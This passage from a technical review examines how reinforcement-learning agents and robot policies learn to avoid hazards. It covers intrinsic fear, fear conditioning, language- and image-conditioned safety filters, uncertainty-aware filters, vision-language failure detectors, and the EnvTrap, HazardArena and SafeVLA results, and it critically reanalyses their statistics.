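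In Denrell's example, an option gives an average reward of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. After the further sampling, a first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, whereas −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. The final estimate is −0.141 on average, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up below zero. More sampling eventually removes the bias, but a learner that avoids the option altogether never gets those samples.

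An invented agent that has learned to judge tiles mainly by colour shows the same asymmetry. It values a harmless red tile at −0.5 (the true value is 0) and a damaging grey tile at −0.1 (the true value is −1). Crossing either tile gains 0.3, and each contact moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way to the true value. The agent crosses the grey tile three times before its estimate falls below −0.3 and it starts going round. It needs five contacts with the red tile to learn that crossing is worthwhile. But if it picks one of four moves at random 5 per cent of the time, it enters the red tile by accident on only 1.25 per cent of its visits, so five contacts take about 400 visits.

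Needless avoidance lasts much longer than failure to avoid a hazard, but a missed hazard may do irreversible damage on first contact. Making an agent more cautious reduces missed hazards but increases needless avoidance, and the agent then produces less evidence that it has become too cautious.

The mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek could be adapted to measure both errors. Researchers could penalise contact with a yellow line during training, then put a red line, a yellow gem or an invisible object on the shortest route and count the detours. The invisible object would show how often an agent goes round by accident. However, whether a detour round the red line was sensible or needless would depend on whether the experimenters had made the line harmful, which the agent could not tell. The objects would also need some visible sign of how they cause harm, or the test could show only a preference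 for colour or shape.

### Intrinsic fear

In the methods described so far, agents learn caution as part of a general estimate of reward. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) instead trained a separate classifier to recognise states that come shortly before a catastrophe. They wanted to stop DQN agents from forgetting dangers they had learned to avoid, a similar problem to the one seen in the Pong agents of Saunders and colleagues.

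Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the last few states before it in a danger buffer, and it stores earlier states in a safe buffer. The number of steps that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The classifier, or fear model, trains on equal numbers of examples from each buffer and outputs a probability F(s) that state s is close to a catastrophe. The program then lowers the value towards which the DQN's estimate moves. Leaving out discounting, the new target is

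target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and λ is the fear factor, which sets the size of the penalty. If the reward is 0, the best next value is 2, λ is 0.5 and the fear model outputs 0.8, the target falls from 2 to 1.6. The agent thus incurs a penalty as it approaches the danger, and the danger buffer keeps old catastrophes available for training even if the agent no longer experiences them.

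Lipton and colleagues illustrated the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary DQN first learned to stay safe but eventually always moved uphill. Agents with intrinsic fear, which adds a penalty for danger, all stopped dying within 14 runs. Intrinsic fear also raised rewards in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. It reduced deaths in Asteroids, but the death rate in Seaquest stayed about the same.

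The right fear radius depended on the task. When balancing a pole on a cart, a radius of about five steps often failed because it was then too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues used 20. A wider radius gives earlier warning but also labels more harmless states as dangerous. They prove that the best policy under an accurate fear model loses at most λε of average reward per step, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is the probability that the original best policy enters the danger zone. If λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. With the same ε and the λ of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, the limit is 0.8, which guarantees very little. The theorem is therefore most useful in tasks where good routes stay well away from danger.

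Training a classifier on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states can also make it overestimate the danger of lookalikes. Suppose that 1 per cent of states are dangerous, and that something red appears in all of these and in 10 per cent of safe states. A state containing something red is then dangerous about 9 per cent of the time, but a classifier that relied only on colour and trained on balanced examples would estimate 91 per cent. Other features could correct this, but only if the safe buffer contained enough harmless red objects seen at close range. An agent that stays away from such objects will add few examples of them.

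Lipton and colleagues trained and evaluated their agents in the same games, with the same hazards. Their theoretical limit on the harm from classifier errors likewise concerns states from the training environment. If the cars in the Atari game Freeway had changed colour, the fear model would have faced the same ambiguity as the maze agents. The fear model would also have had no direct effect on a finished agent, because it changes only the training target.

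### Fear conditioning from 38 examples

Intrinsic fear requires the agent to experience catastrophes first. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to avoid this by showing a network a few examples of dangerous behaviour. They prepared 38 short sequences in which an agent approached danger in three moves and 38 in which it moved in other directions.

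The network reads three successive images and compares them with encoded examples in an external memory, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the encodings. It then estimates the probability that the agent's recent movements belong to the dangerous class. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward proportional to it. The lower the threshold, the more loosely the movements can resemble the examples and still be penalised.

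The test environment was Sidewalk, a simulated pavement with a distant goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty, and episodes last at most 150 steps. Sanchez and colleagues trained PPO agents for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Mean episode length | Mean task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 |
| PPO with fear based on single images | 60.8 ± 18.5 | 0.000 |
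| PPO with fear, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 ± 9.1 | 0.001 |
| PPO with fear, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 ± 10.9 | 0.000 |
| PPO with fear, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 ± 6.5 | 0.001 |
| Earlier method given an optimal policy | not reported | 0.769 |

The agents hardly ever reached the goal, so a longer episode mostly means that the agent stayed out of the street for longer. The two lower thresholds seem to have helped, though the gain is modest for five runs. At the highest threshold, agents survived for slightly less time than with PPO alone. A mean reward of 0.001 gives little support to Sanchez and colleagues' claim that their agent can solve such environments. The highest reward they list for an agent with fear conditioning was only 0.082.

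Fear backfired in the version that used single images. The agent constantly received a small negative reward, so it did best by ending the episode early, and the quickest way to do that was to walk into the street. At the lowest threshold, Sanchez and colleagues saw extreme risk aversion, which they compare to an anxiety disorder. In one run, the agent moved to a place where the network found no sign of danger. The researchers recommend against using the method in critical infrastructure because a badly chosen threshold could lead to unexpected risks.

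None of the tests involved a new kind of danger. The examples came from Sidewalk, where the agents then trained, and the danger was the same in both the examples and the training. The experiment therefore tested how few examples an agent needs to avoid a known hazard. Replacing the street with a pond would have tested whether the network had learned anything about leaving the pavement that did not depend on how the street looked.

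## A robot safety filter tested on unfamiliar objects

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) used different hazards for training and testing, unlike Sanchez and colleagues. They trained a safety filter to keep a simulated robot arm away from a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book, then tested it without further training on a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box.

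A user tells the filter what to avoid in a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". Each training object was therefore a hazard in some episodes and harmless in others, so to do well the filter had to connect the words with the object instead of always avoiding milk boxes. This removes one shortcut, much as the harmless red tile did in the linear example, but the filter could still learn three separate pairs of names and objects, which would not help it with a fourth object.

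Adding the sentence to the robot's own instructions may not be enough. Tabbara and colleagues tried this with π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. In one example, they told it not to hit or grasp any object, but it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

### A critic that estimates the closest approach

The filter relies on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. A reachability critic estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on, whereas the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues estimated the probability of a later failure.

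The calculation starts from a failure function h, which is negative in states that count as failures. For a sentence c that names an object, it is

h(s, c) = distance from the arm to the named object − threshold

The distance takes in the whole arm and anything it is holding, and the threshold is 2 centimetres. If the sentence names two objects, the nearer one counts. The value of a state is then

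V(s) = min{h(s), max V(s′)}

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the available actions. The maximum picks the safest action. The minimum keeps the worst moment of the whole route, so a later retreat cannot make up for a collision. Suppose that the arm is 10 centimetres from the milk box, which makes h equal to 8, and that it is moving quickly. If the best evasive movement brings it within 3 centimetres before it turns away, V is 1. If the best it can manage is 1 centimetre, V is −1, and the arm can no longer avoid failure although it is still 10 centimetres away.

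Tabbara and colleagues train a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the corresponding value of taking action a first. After each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards

(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min{h(s), max Q(s′, a′)}

where γ is a discount factor. If h is 8 and the best next value is −1, the target is 3.5 with γ = 0.5 but −0.91 with γ = 0.99. Only the higher setting gives a warning at this point.

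The simulator supplied the exact distances used in training, so the critic had a correct signal for every collision. Collisions were a penalised harm in the same sense as the lava.

### From a sentence to a changed movement

The critic evaluates an action using the output of π0.5's vision-language component, without access to these distances. The component processes two camera images, the sentence and the gripper's position together. It produces 968 lists of 2,048 numbers, which the filter averages into one list.

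A simple controller that ignores the sentence proposes an action 20 times per simulated second. If the critic's estimate for that action is above a small margin, the arm carries it out. Otherwise the program makes 100 slightly altered copies of the action, discards those that fall short of the margin and picks the remaining one closest to the original. If none passes, it uses the average action of a second network, which learned alongside the critic to choose the safest movement. The whole process takes about 220 milliseconds, but the control rate allows only 50. The simulation can pause while the filter runs, but a real arm would need a faster version.

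The first experiments used only familiar objects. The arm had to put a block in a goal region (Safe Grab) or wipe up dirt (Safe Wipe) in 50 scenes. Without a filter, it collided with a named object in 76 per cent of Safe Grab scenes and 84 per cent of Safe Wipe scenes. The filter lowered these figures to 46 and 72 per cent, but it also cut the share of blocks delivered from 100 to 40 per cent and the share of dirt wiped from 62 to about 6 per cent.

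A version that received exact positions also collided in 46 per cent of Safe Grab scenes, so poor vision was not the only problem. The controller kept proposing the same route, so the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle. When two named objects stood close together, steering away from one could make the arm hit the other.

### The moka pot, the yellow book and the white box

A filter could reduce collisions by keeping the arm away from every object, regardless of which one the sentence named. To check for this, Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in each scene, named one of them and ran the scene twice. In one run, the controller steered the arm toward the named object, which the filter was supposed to stop it from touching. In the other, it steered the arm toward the unnamed object, which the arm was allowed to touch. They did this first with training objects and then with the new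 ones.

| Task | Objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unnamed object | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab | Familiar | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Safe Grab | New | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Safe Wipe | Familiar | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Safe Wipe | New | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

The gap measures how much difference the sentence made. A filter that ignored the sentence would have a gap of about zero, however cautious it was, and a perfect filter would have a gap of 100 points.

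In Safe Grab, the gap between named and unnamed objects nearly disappeared when the objects were new. The arm hit the named object twice as often as it had with familiar objects, and it made fewer permitted contacts. Tabbara and colleagues did not run the new scenes without a filter, but the controller steered the arm straight at its target and would probably have touched it nearly every time. On that assumption, the filter prevented 48 per cent of contacts with the new named objects and 40 per cent with the new unnamed ones, so the behaviour that transferred was mostly a general avoidance of contact.

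In Safe Wipe, contact with both objects became more common, so the filter seems to have intervened less overall. The gap hardly changed, but it was small even with familiar objects.

Tabbara and colleagues do not say how many scenes they used in the two-object tests, but every rate is a multiple of 2 per cent, which fits the 50 scenes of their main comparison. With 50 runs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 12 points for a rate of 26 per cent and 14 points for a rate of 52 per cent. Safe Grab's gap fell by 40 points, with a margin of about 26, so the loss of discrimination is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The remaining gap of 8 points has a margin of 19 and is compatible with no discrimination. In Safe Wipe, neither gap is clearly above zero. These margins treat all runs as independent and leave out variation between training seeds, which could matter because the researchers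 used only one.

The new objects may also have been physically harder to avoid, and Tabbara and colleagues report no comparison with a filter trained on them. They also pool the results for all three objects. Separate figures would have shown whether avoidance depended on resemblance to the training objects, since the yellow book differs from the training book mainly in colour, while the moka pot has no close counterpart.

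Averaging the 968 lists into one could have lost details about where objects were. Tabbara and colleagues tested a learned weighting instead, but only on familiar objects. The weighting widened the gap in Safe Grab from 48 to 58 points but narrowed it in Safe Wipe from 18 to 4. Storing the unaveraged lists for training would raise the memory required from about 0.8 to 740 gigabytes.

### Choosing a block by colour or shape

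A third task, Stack Blocks, separated colour from shape. The sentence named the next block to pick up, as in "grasp the red cube". A run counted as correct if the arm grasped only the right blocks in the right order, even if it did not finish the stack.

| Blocks | What changed | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Nothing | 80% |
| Three | New colours | 82% |
| Three | New colours, and cylinders instead of cubes | 72% |
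| Three | The same, but the sentence still said "cube" | 64% |
| Three | A cylinder and a cube of the same colour | 62% |
| Four | Nothing | 64% |
| Four | New colours | 44% |

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter used both colour and shape. When the sentence named the wrong shape, only the colour could identify the block, and when both blocks had the same colour, only the shape could. But one block always served as the base, so in the three-block version only two were left to choose between, and picking the first at random would give the correct order up to half the time. If this version also had 50 scenes, 62 per cent is not clearly better than that.

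The filter could also have used position as a shortcut. The researchers wanted the unfiltered controller to fail, so they placed the blocks so that the nearest one was never the correct one at the start. With two blocks, the correct one was therefore always the farther one. If training followed the same rule, as their description suggests, a filter could have scored well by steering towards the farther block without using the sentence. With four blocks, this rule still leaves two candidates for the first grasp, which may be one reason that new colours reduced performance more there. The filter did not rely on position alone, since the four-block score of 44 per cent is well above the one in six expected from random choices. Placing the correct block nearest in some scenes would show how much position contributed.

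In Stack Blocks, the filter had to find the right block, not avoid harm. The task's failure function is positive only when the gripper is close to the named block, so the arm starts each stage in "failure" and the filter has to bring it to the target. These results belong with the maze experiments on coloured lines and gems, where agents also learned to seek an object.

### The user names the hazard

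In the object test, the user told the filter that the moka pot was a hazard. Only that statement made the pot harmful, and in another run the same pot was harmless. The test therefore measures whether the filter can apply a known rule to a new object. A robot that met a black hob after learning about a glowing hotplate would have a harder task, because it would have to recognise the harm without being told.

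The objects were new to the filter, but Tabbara and colleagues point out that π0.5's vision-language component had probably been pretrained on similar ones. They hoped this would help the filter generalise. The poor result in Safe Grab suggests that a pretrained representation of an object does not guarantee a correct response to it. The critic had learned its values from only three objects, and its training did not require it to treat "moka pot" the same way as "milk box".

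*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a robot navigation system that keeps these two steps apart. A language model turns an instruction into a structured rule, the system locates the relevant objects in three dimensions, and a controller that plans ahead enforces the rule. A new object only needs to be located correctly, because the controller works with its position and does not have to learn a response to each object. The approach only works for rules the controller can express, such as keeping a certain distance.

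Tabbara and colleagues also kept the type of constraint the same. They tested a filter trained on "avoid the milk box" with "avoid the moka pot", but never with a different kind of rule, such as keeping a cup upright. They list transfer between types of constraint as an unsolved problem.

### A picture of what to avoid

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image. To forbid a robot arm from sweeping objects into one corner of a table, the user supplies a picture of objects in that corner. The filter uses the same recursion as before, but its failure function is the negative of the similarity between the current situation and the picture. The value therefore shows how similar to the picture the situation will become even if the robot tries to prevent it.

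A world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after an action, represents both the picture and the current situation as lists of numbers. Another network adjusts these lists so that they are similar only when the relevant objects are in similar places. To decide when the lists are too similar, Agrawal and colleagues collect pairs of images that a user would regard as the same failure and choose a similarity limit that a set share of the pairs meet or exceed. With 99 pairs and a target of 90 per cent, for example, the limit is the similarity of the 90th most similar pair.

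During training, any image from the world model's data could serve as the constraint. In a simulated driving task with 50 constraint images, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states) was 94.2 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent for a filter trained for one fixed constraint. When Agrawal and colleagues used only nine representative constraints and matched each test image to the nearest one, balanced accuracy fell to 84.5 per cent.

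On a real robot arm, *AnySafe* compared its filter with three fixed filters, each trained to protect one region of the table. Its filter then received an image of a place between two of the regions. It recognised sweeping objects there as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did.

The filter's hazard avoidance transferred to a new location for a known kind of failure, and that location lay between familiar ones. The network that measures similarity had learned from the objects' positions, so nothing in its training would have led it to register a harm that depended on something else, such as heat. Agrawal and colleagues state that their filter adapts only to images seen in the world model's training and that unseen constraints remain an open problem.

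### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

Both filters need a user to specify the hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tried to protect a robot from failures that nobody had specified. A world model can make wrong predictions with high confidence about places absent from its training data. In one of their examples, a simulated car drove into an unfamiliar forbidden area, and the model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. An ordinary filter that relied on this prediction would let the car continue.

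Their method trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. The new failure function is

min{h, κ × (ε − u)}

where u is the disagreement, ε is the highest acceptable level and κ is a scaling constant. If h is 8, u is 0.7, ε is 0.5 and κ is 10, the result is −2, so the state counts as a failure although no known hazard is near. The recursion then steers the robot away from such states in advance.

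In one driving test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden area. The filter still identified, with a balanced accuracy of 94 per cent, the states from which the car would end up in that area. It would probably have treated a harmless area the same way if that area had been missing from the data.

Seo and colleagues also had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41 per cent of attempts without a filter, 30 per cent with an ordinary reachability filter and 20 per cent with their filter. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 per cent. The training data already contained failures at this task, so the improvement came from handling unfamiliar situations around a known hazard.

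Such a filter might have prevented more collisions in the moka pot case, but it would have had no basis for distinguishing the named object from the unnamed one. Like the gridworld ensemble, it offers no protection if all the networks make the same mistake.

### Vision-language models as judges of failure

A distance-based failure function works for collisions but not for a spilled drink or an unstable container. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could in principle recognise such failures and provide the training signal. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of them on 500 simulated images, half of which showed a failure. Each prompt named one or two objects to avoid and specified that touching, moving or toppling them counted as a failure.

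| Model | Overall accuracy | Failures recognised | Safe images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6% | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy but missed 43.6 per cent of failures, so a critic trained on its labels would learn that many collisions were safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected more failures, but only because it labelled most images as failures. Giving the models ten consecutive frames did not help, and Gemini then recognised only 37.6 per cent of the sequences that contained a failure. Some of the errors came from basic perception, since even Gemini identified the object nearest the gripper only 73 per cent of the time. Tabbara and colleagues therefore kept the simulator's distances as their training signal.

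Detectors show a similar weakness on recordings of mostly real robots. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on whether they could tell if a robot had completed its task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Completing a task is different from avoiding harm, but judging either can depend on seeing whether two things touched. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. No model exceeded 60 per cent on assembly tasks where success depended on physical contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success.

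Training models specifically to detect failures did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five purpose-built failure detectors with their original models, and all five did worse than the originals. *Guardian* (2025), which introduced one of the purpose-built detectors, found that two earlier detectors trained only on simulated failures transferred poorly to real robots.

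## Familiar objects in arrangements that make an action dangerous

A robot can recognise every object in a scene and still cause an accident, because the effect of an action depends on how the objects are arranged. Pulling a book off a desk is harmless if a vase stands beside the book, but not if the vase is on top of it. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on changes in arrangement like this one. It treats them as a form of attack, since anyone who can move things in a shared room could make them, but the same arrangements could also occur by accident.

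### A safe scene, a dangerous scene and a control

Each test uses three versions of a scene, with the same objects and the same instruction, such as "clear the desk". In the safe scene, the usual action completes the task. In the dangerous scene, the object that the robot removes is holding up a heavy one, which then falls. In the control, the heavy object is also out of its usual place, but it stands beside the other object, so nothing falls.

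Comparing only the safe and dangerous scenes would not show why a robot did more damage in the dangerous one. The unfamiliar picture might simply have disrupted its movements, as a small change to the Amidar board disrupted the agent of Witty and colleagues. The control scene looks about as unusual as the dangerous one, so a robot with this problem would do damage there too. Liu and colleagues accepted a set of three scenes only after checking that nothing fell by itself, that the usual action did harm only in the dangerous scene, and that five volunteers found the layouts plausible.

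The control also exposes caution that depends on single objects. Suppose that an agent values pulling out the book by adding up a weight for each object present:

value = book weight + vase weight

Both objects are present in the dangerous scene and in the control scene. If the agent's features record only which objects are present, it assigns the same value to pulling out the book in each scene, whatever its weights, so it will pull out the book in both or in neither. To distinguish the scenes, it needs a feature for the relation between the objects, such as "vase on book". It must also link that feature specifically to pulling out the book, since lifting the vase off first would be safe. The earlier tile example didn't require a relational feature because the harm was a property of the tile itself.

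The benchmark has 143 scene templates in seven families, some of which test causal arrangement better than others. In one family an object supports another, in a second an object is in the path of a moving door, and in a third an obstacle is between the robot and its target. In others, the danger comes mainly from the robot's movement or the instruction, as when a grip is too shallow, a movement is too fast, or plastic is placed in a hot pan. Rearranging the objects would probably not make it safe to put plastic in a hot pan. The support family tests causal arrangement most clearly, and the tested models caused harm in 85 to 95 per cent of its dangerous scenes.

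### Unchanged actions with different outcomes

Liu and colleagues tested five action policies and two world models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero. Four of the policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), the same type as π0.5. The fifth, ACT, maps camera images to movements.

| Model | Success in safe scenes | Harm in dangerous scenes | Harm in controls | Actions unchanged between safe and dangerous scenes |
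|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 84.3% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0% | 90.0% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 85.7% |
| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 87.1% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0% | 82.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 85.7% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| DreamZero | 80.0% | 86.4% | 0% | 84.3% |

All seven models caused harm in most dangerous scenes and in almost none of the controls. In more than 90 per cent of the scene pairs, a model took the same first eight actions in the safe and dangerous versions. Episodes lasted at most 16 steps, so differences in its actions probably came mostly in the second half, and some may have been reactions to an accident that had already begun.

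In every scene, the models identified the object they had to handle. Their accuracy was near chance on questions about what an action would cause, but much higher on questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object was supporting another. They could therefore extract at least some of the relevant information from the image without using it to predict the outcome.

The gap between dangerous scenes and controls is far too large to be a sampling error, but the exact rates are less certain. With 20 trials in each of seven families, the margin of error for a harm rate of 80 per cent is about 7 points, so most differences between models could be due to chance. In a separate evaluation of matched pairs, Liu and colleagues counted how often a model succeeded in the safe scene and then did harm in the dangerous one. They reported 55.7 per cent for Cosmos Policy, although the rates in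 the table imply at least 67.1 per cent (85.7 + 81.4 − 100).

Physical robots showed the same gap. Across three of the policies and 420 trials per condition, they caused harm in 82.4 per cent of dangerous scenes and 1.2 per cent of controls. They completed the task in only 59.0 per cent of safe scenes. Causing an accident can take less skill than completing the task. For example, if a robot pulls out a support and then drops it, the robot has failed at the task, but whatever rested on the support still falls.

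### What the low rate in the controls means

The controls show that the accidents depended on the dangerous relation between the objects. They do not show that any model recognised the control as harmless. Liu and colleagues kept only scenes in which the usual action is harmful in one version and harmless in the other, so a robot that paid no attention to the arrangement would also do no harm in the controls. Three imaginary robots illustrate this:

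| Imaginary robot | Harm in dangerous scenes | Harm in controls | Tasks completed in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the usual action | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Stops whenever something has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognises the dangerous relation | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tested models behaved much like the first robot. Only the last column distinguishes an overcautious robot from one that understands the danger, and the published results for the controls include harm but not task completion. This gap hardly matters for the unprotected models, which plainly did not stop, but it does for any safety component added to them, because that component might simply be overcautious.

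The results also do not show why the models kept to the same actions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a test of behaviour cannot separate poor prediction from errors of perception or movement. Another possible explanation is that the action policies learned mainly by imitation, which adjusts a policy to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations. Such training has no reward for a harmful outcome to lower, so even a policy that represented the falling vase internally would have no incentive to avoid it. The results therefore bear only indirectly on reinforcement learning, in which the consequences of an action can affect what the agent learns.

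Ten volunteers looked at 30 images, each with its instruction, and judged whether the proposed action would be dangerous. They recognised 96.0 per cent of the dangerous scenes and 95.3 per cent of the safe ones, a balanced accuracy of 95.7 per cent, so the hazards were visible. But the researchers asked the volunteers directly about danger, whereas they gave the policies only a task to complete. The 30 scenes also included no controls, so a volunteer could have done fairly well just by noticing that something was in an odd place.

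### More skill and more harm

A policy that learns only to reproduce safe demonstrations could become more dangerous with more training. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HazardArena* with pairs of tasks that need the same movements, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. Both tasks have the same layout, but the instruction and the roles of the objects change, so a robot that causes harm is doing what the user asked. In EnvTrap, the instruction stays the same and the harm is a side effect.

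Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on 600 demonstrations of safe tasks. In a task with an electrical outlet, π0's success rate on the safe version rose from 8 to 47 per cent during training. Its completion rate on the dangerous version also rose, from 2 to 44 per cent, so its low early rate of harm came from a lack of skill.

The researchers also recorded how often a robot reached the position just before the irreversible step, so that they would not mistake clumsiness for caution. In the outlet task, π0 reached it in 78 per cent of safe runs and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, which means many of the dangerous runs that ended without harm were near misses. The gap was much larger in a microwave task, at 35 per cent of safe runs and 11 per cent of dangerous ones. The lower rate might reflect caution, or the policy may have been less able to carry out an unfamiliar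 instruction, because it had trained only on the safe version.

### Adding a predictor of consequences

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the accidents with a separate predictor. They used supervised learning to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B, a pretrained vision-language model, on images paired with a proposed action, a label of safe or hazardous, and a sentence describing the consequence. When the predictor classifies an action as hazardous, the system blocks it and the policy must replan. The wider data set included harmless rearrangements, which could serve the same purpose as the harmless red tile in the linear example.

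| Policy | Harm without predictor | Harm with predictor | Harm with predictor, held-out templates | Safe-scene success without predictor | Safe-scene success with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 92.9% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 95.7% | 86.4% |
| RT-2 | 81.4% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 84.3% | 80.0% |
| ACT | 84.3% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 85.7% | 82.1% |
| RDT | 78.6% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 88.6% | 84.3% |

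Harm was almost as rare on templates left out of the predictor's training. These templates came from the same benchmark and seven families, so the result shows transfer to new examples of known mechanisms. The published figures also omit how often protected robots succeeded in the controls, so the predictor may have blocked some harmless actions merely because the scene looked odd.

Pretraining seems to account for much of the protection. Without the specialised training, harm was 25.7 per cent and success in safe scenes was 58.6 per cent. Prompting the same predictor to reason about safety reduced harm to 20.3 per cent and raised success to 67.2 per cent. The specialised training reduced harm to 7.1 per cent and raised success to 81.8 per cent, so it made the predictor both better at catching hazards and less disruptive when there were none.

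A harder test used two tasks that GPT-5 had proposed without access to the benchmark's categories or training data. In one, opening a drawer made an object fall, and in the other, a door swung into an object. Three policies first learned the harmless versions, but the predictor received no further training. The predictor reduced the rate of harm from 84.2 per cent (101 of 120 runs) to 24.2 per cent (29 of 120), while success in safe scenes fell from 63.3 to 55.8 per cent. For each policy, the remaining rate of harm was at least twice that on the held-out templates.

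The original data already included objects in the path of a moving door, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the door task doesn't involve a new mechanism. The drawer task is more interesting, but they report only combined accident totals for the two tasks. Without the predictor, at least 41 of the 101 accidents must have happened in the 60 drawer runs, and with it, at most 29 accidents could have happened in those runs. The predictor therefore prevented some drawer accidents however the totals were divided, although the accident rate in the drawer runs with the predictor could have been anywhere from 0 to 48 per cent. An object that falls when a drawer moves is also fairly similar to one that falls when its support moves. Liu and colleagues claim only that the predictor transferred to new tasks, and the evidence supports that.

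On physical robots, the predictor reduced the overall rate of harm from 82.4 to 19.5 per cent, but the robots still hit obstacles in 35 to 50 per cent of the trials designed to test for collisions. Chen and colleagues found uneven results with a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as the judge. It always allowed the robot to throw valuables such as a gold ring into the bin. It also raised the most false alarms about fire, apparently because visible flames, which often accompany harm but are not enough to cause it, triggered a warning even when the task was safe.

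### Training the policy to behave defensively

Designers could also train the policy itself to deal with dangerous arrangements, instead of adding a predictor. Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on examples of defensive behaviour. It still did harm in 49.3 per cent of dangerous scenes and succeeded in only 37.9 per cent of safe ones.

Even the reduction in harm is doubtful evidence of caution. Success fell by a larger proportion than harm relative to each of the five policies. Compared with the original OpenVLA, for instance, harm fell by 38 per cent and success by 53 per cent. A robot that had simply become worse at moving objects could produce this result. Counting how often the robot reached the step just before the accident, as Chen and colleagues did, would help show whether it had stopped deliberately.

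This result comes from one training configuration, which used examples of correct behaviour and no penalty for accidents. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might not do as badly.

### Reinforcement learning with a cost for toppled objects

The nearest reinforcement learning counterpart is *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It used PPO with a separate cost signal to further train SPOC, a policy that had learned by imitation to find and pick up objects in simulated houses. The robot incurred a cost of 1 each time it committed one of five kinds of violation: colliding or getting stuck in tight corners, hitting things it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile items near its target, toppling precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment. Toppling is the closest to EnvTrap because it includes indirect accidents, such as bumping a table so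 that a knife falls off.

As in the successor-feature method, the policy maximises reward minus λ times cost. After each round of training, λ changes according to

new λ = old λ + α × (average cost − limit)

but never falls below zero. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 per cent of the cost of FLaRe, a similar policy that reinforcement learning had trained for task success alone. In the object-finding task this gives a limit of about 2.3. With their α of 0.035, an average cost of 11.6 would raise λ by 0.32 in one round, and a cost of 1.9 would lower it by 0.015. The pressure to avoid violations therefore grows quickly while the robot is unsafe and eases slowly once it keeps within the limit.

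The researchers tested the robots in houses they had not used for training. The table gives the success rate and average cost per episode.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

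Constrained training cut FLaRe's total cost over the three tasks by 83.58 per cent. In a breakdown by type of harm, corners and unseen obstacles made up 96 per cent of FLaRe's cost, so the total is a poor measure of how the training affected causal arrangements. The cost of toppling precarious objects fell from 0.220 to 0.055 per episode, and that of damaging fragile collections fell from 0.250 to 0.025. The houses were new, so this is some evidence that caution about a penalised relation can carry over to new examples of it.

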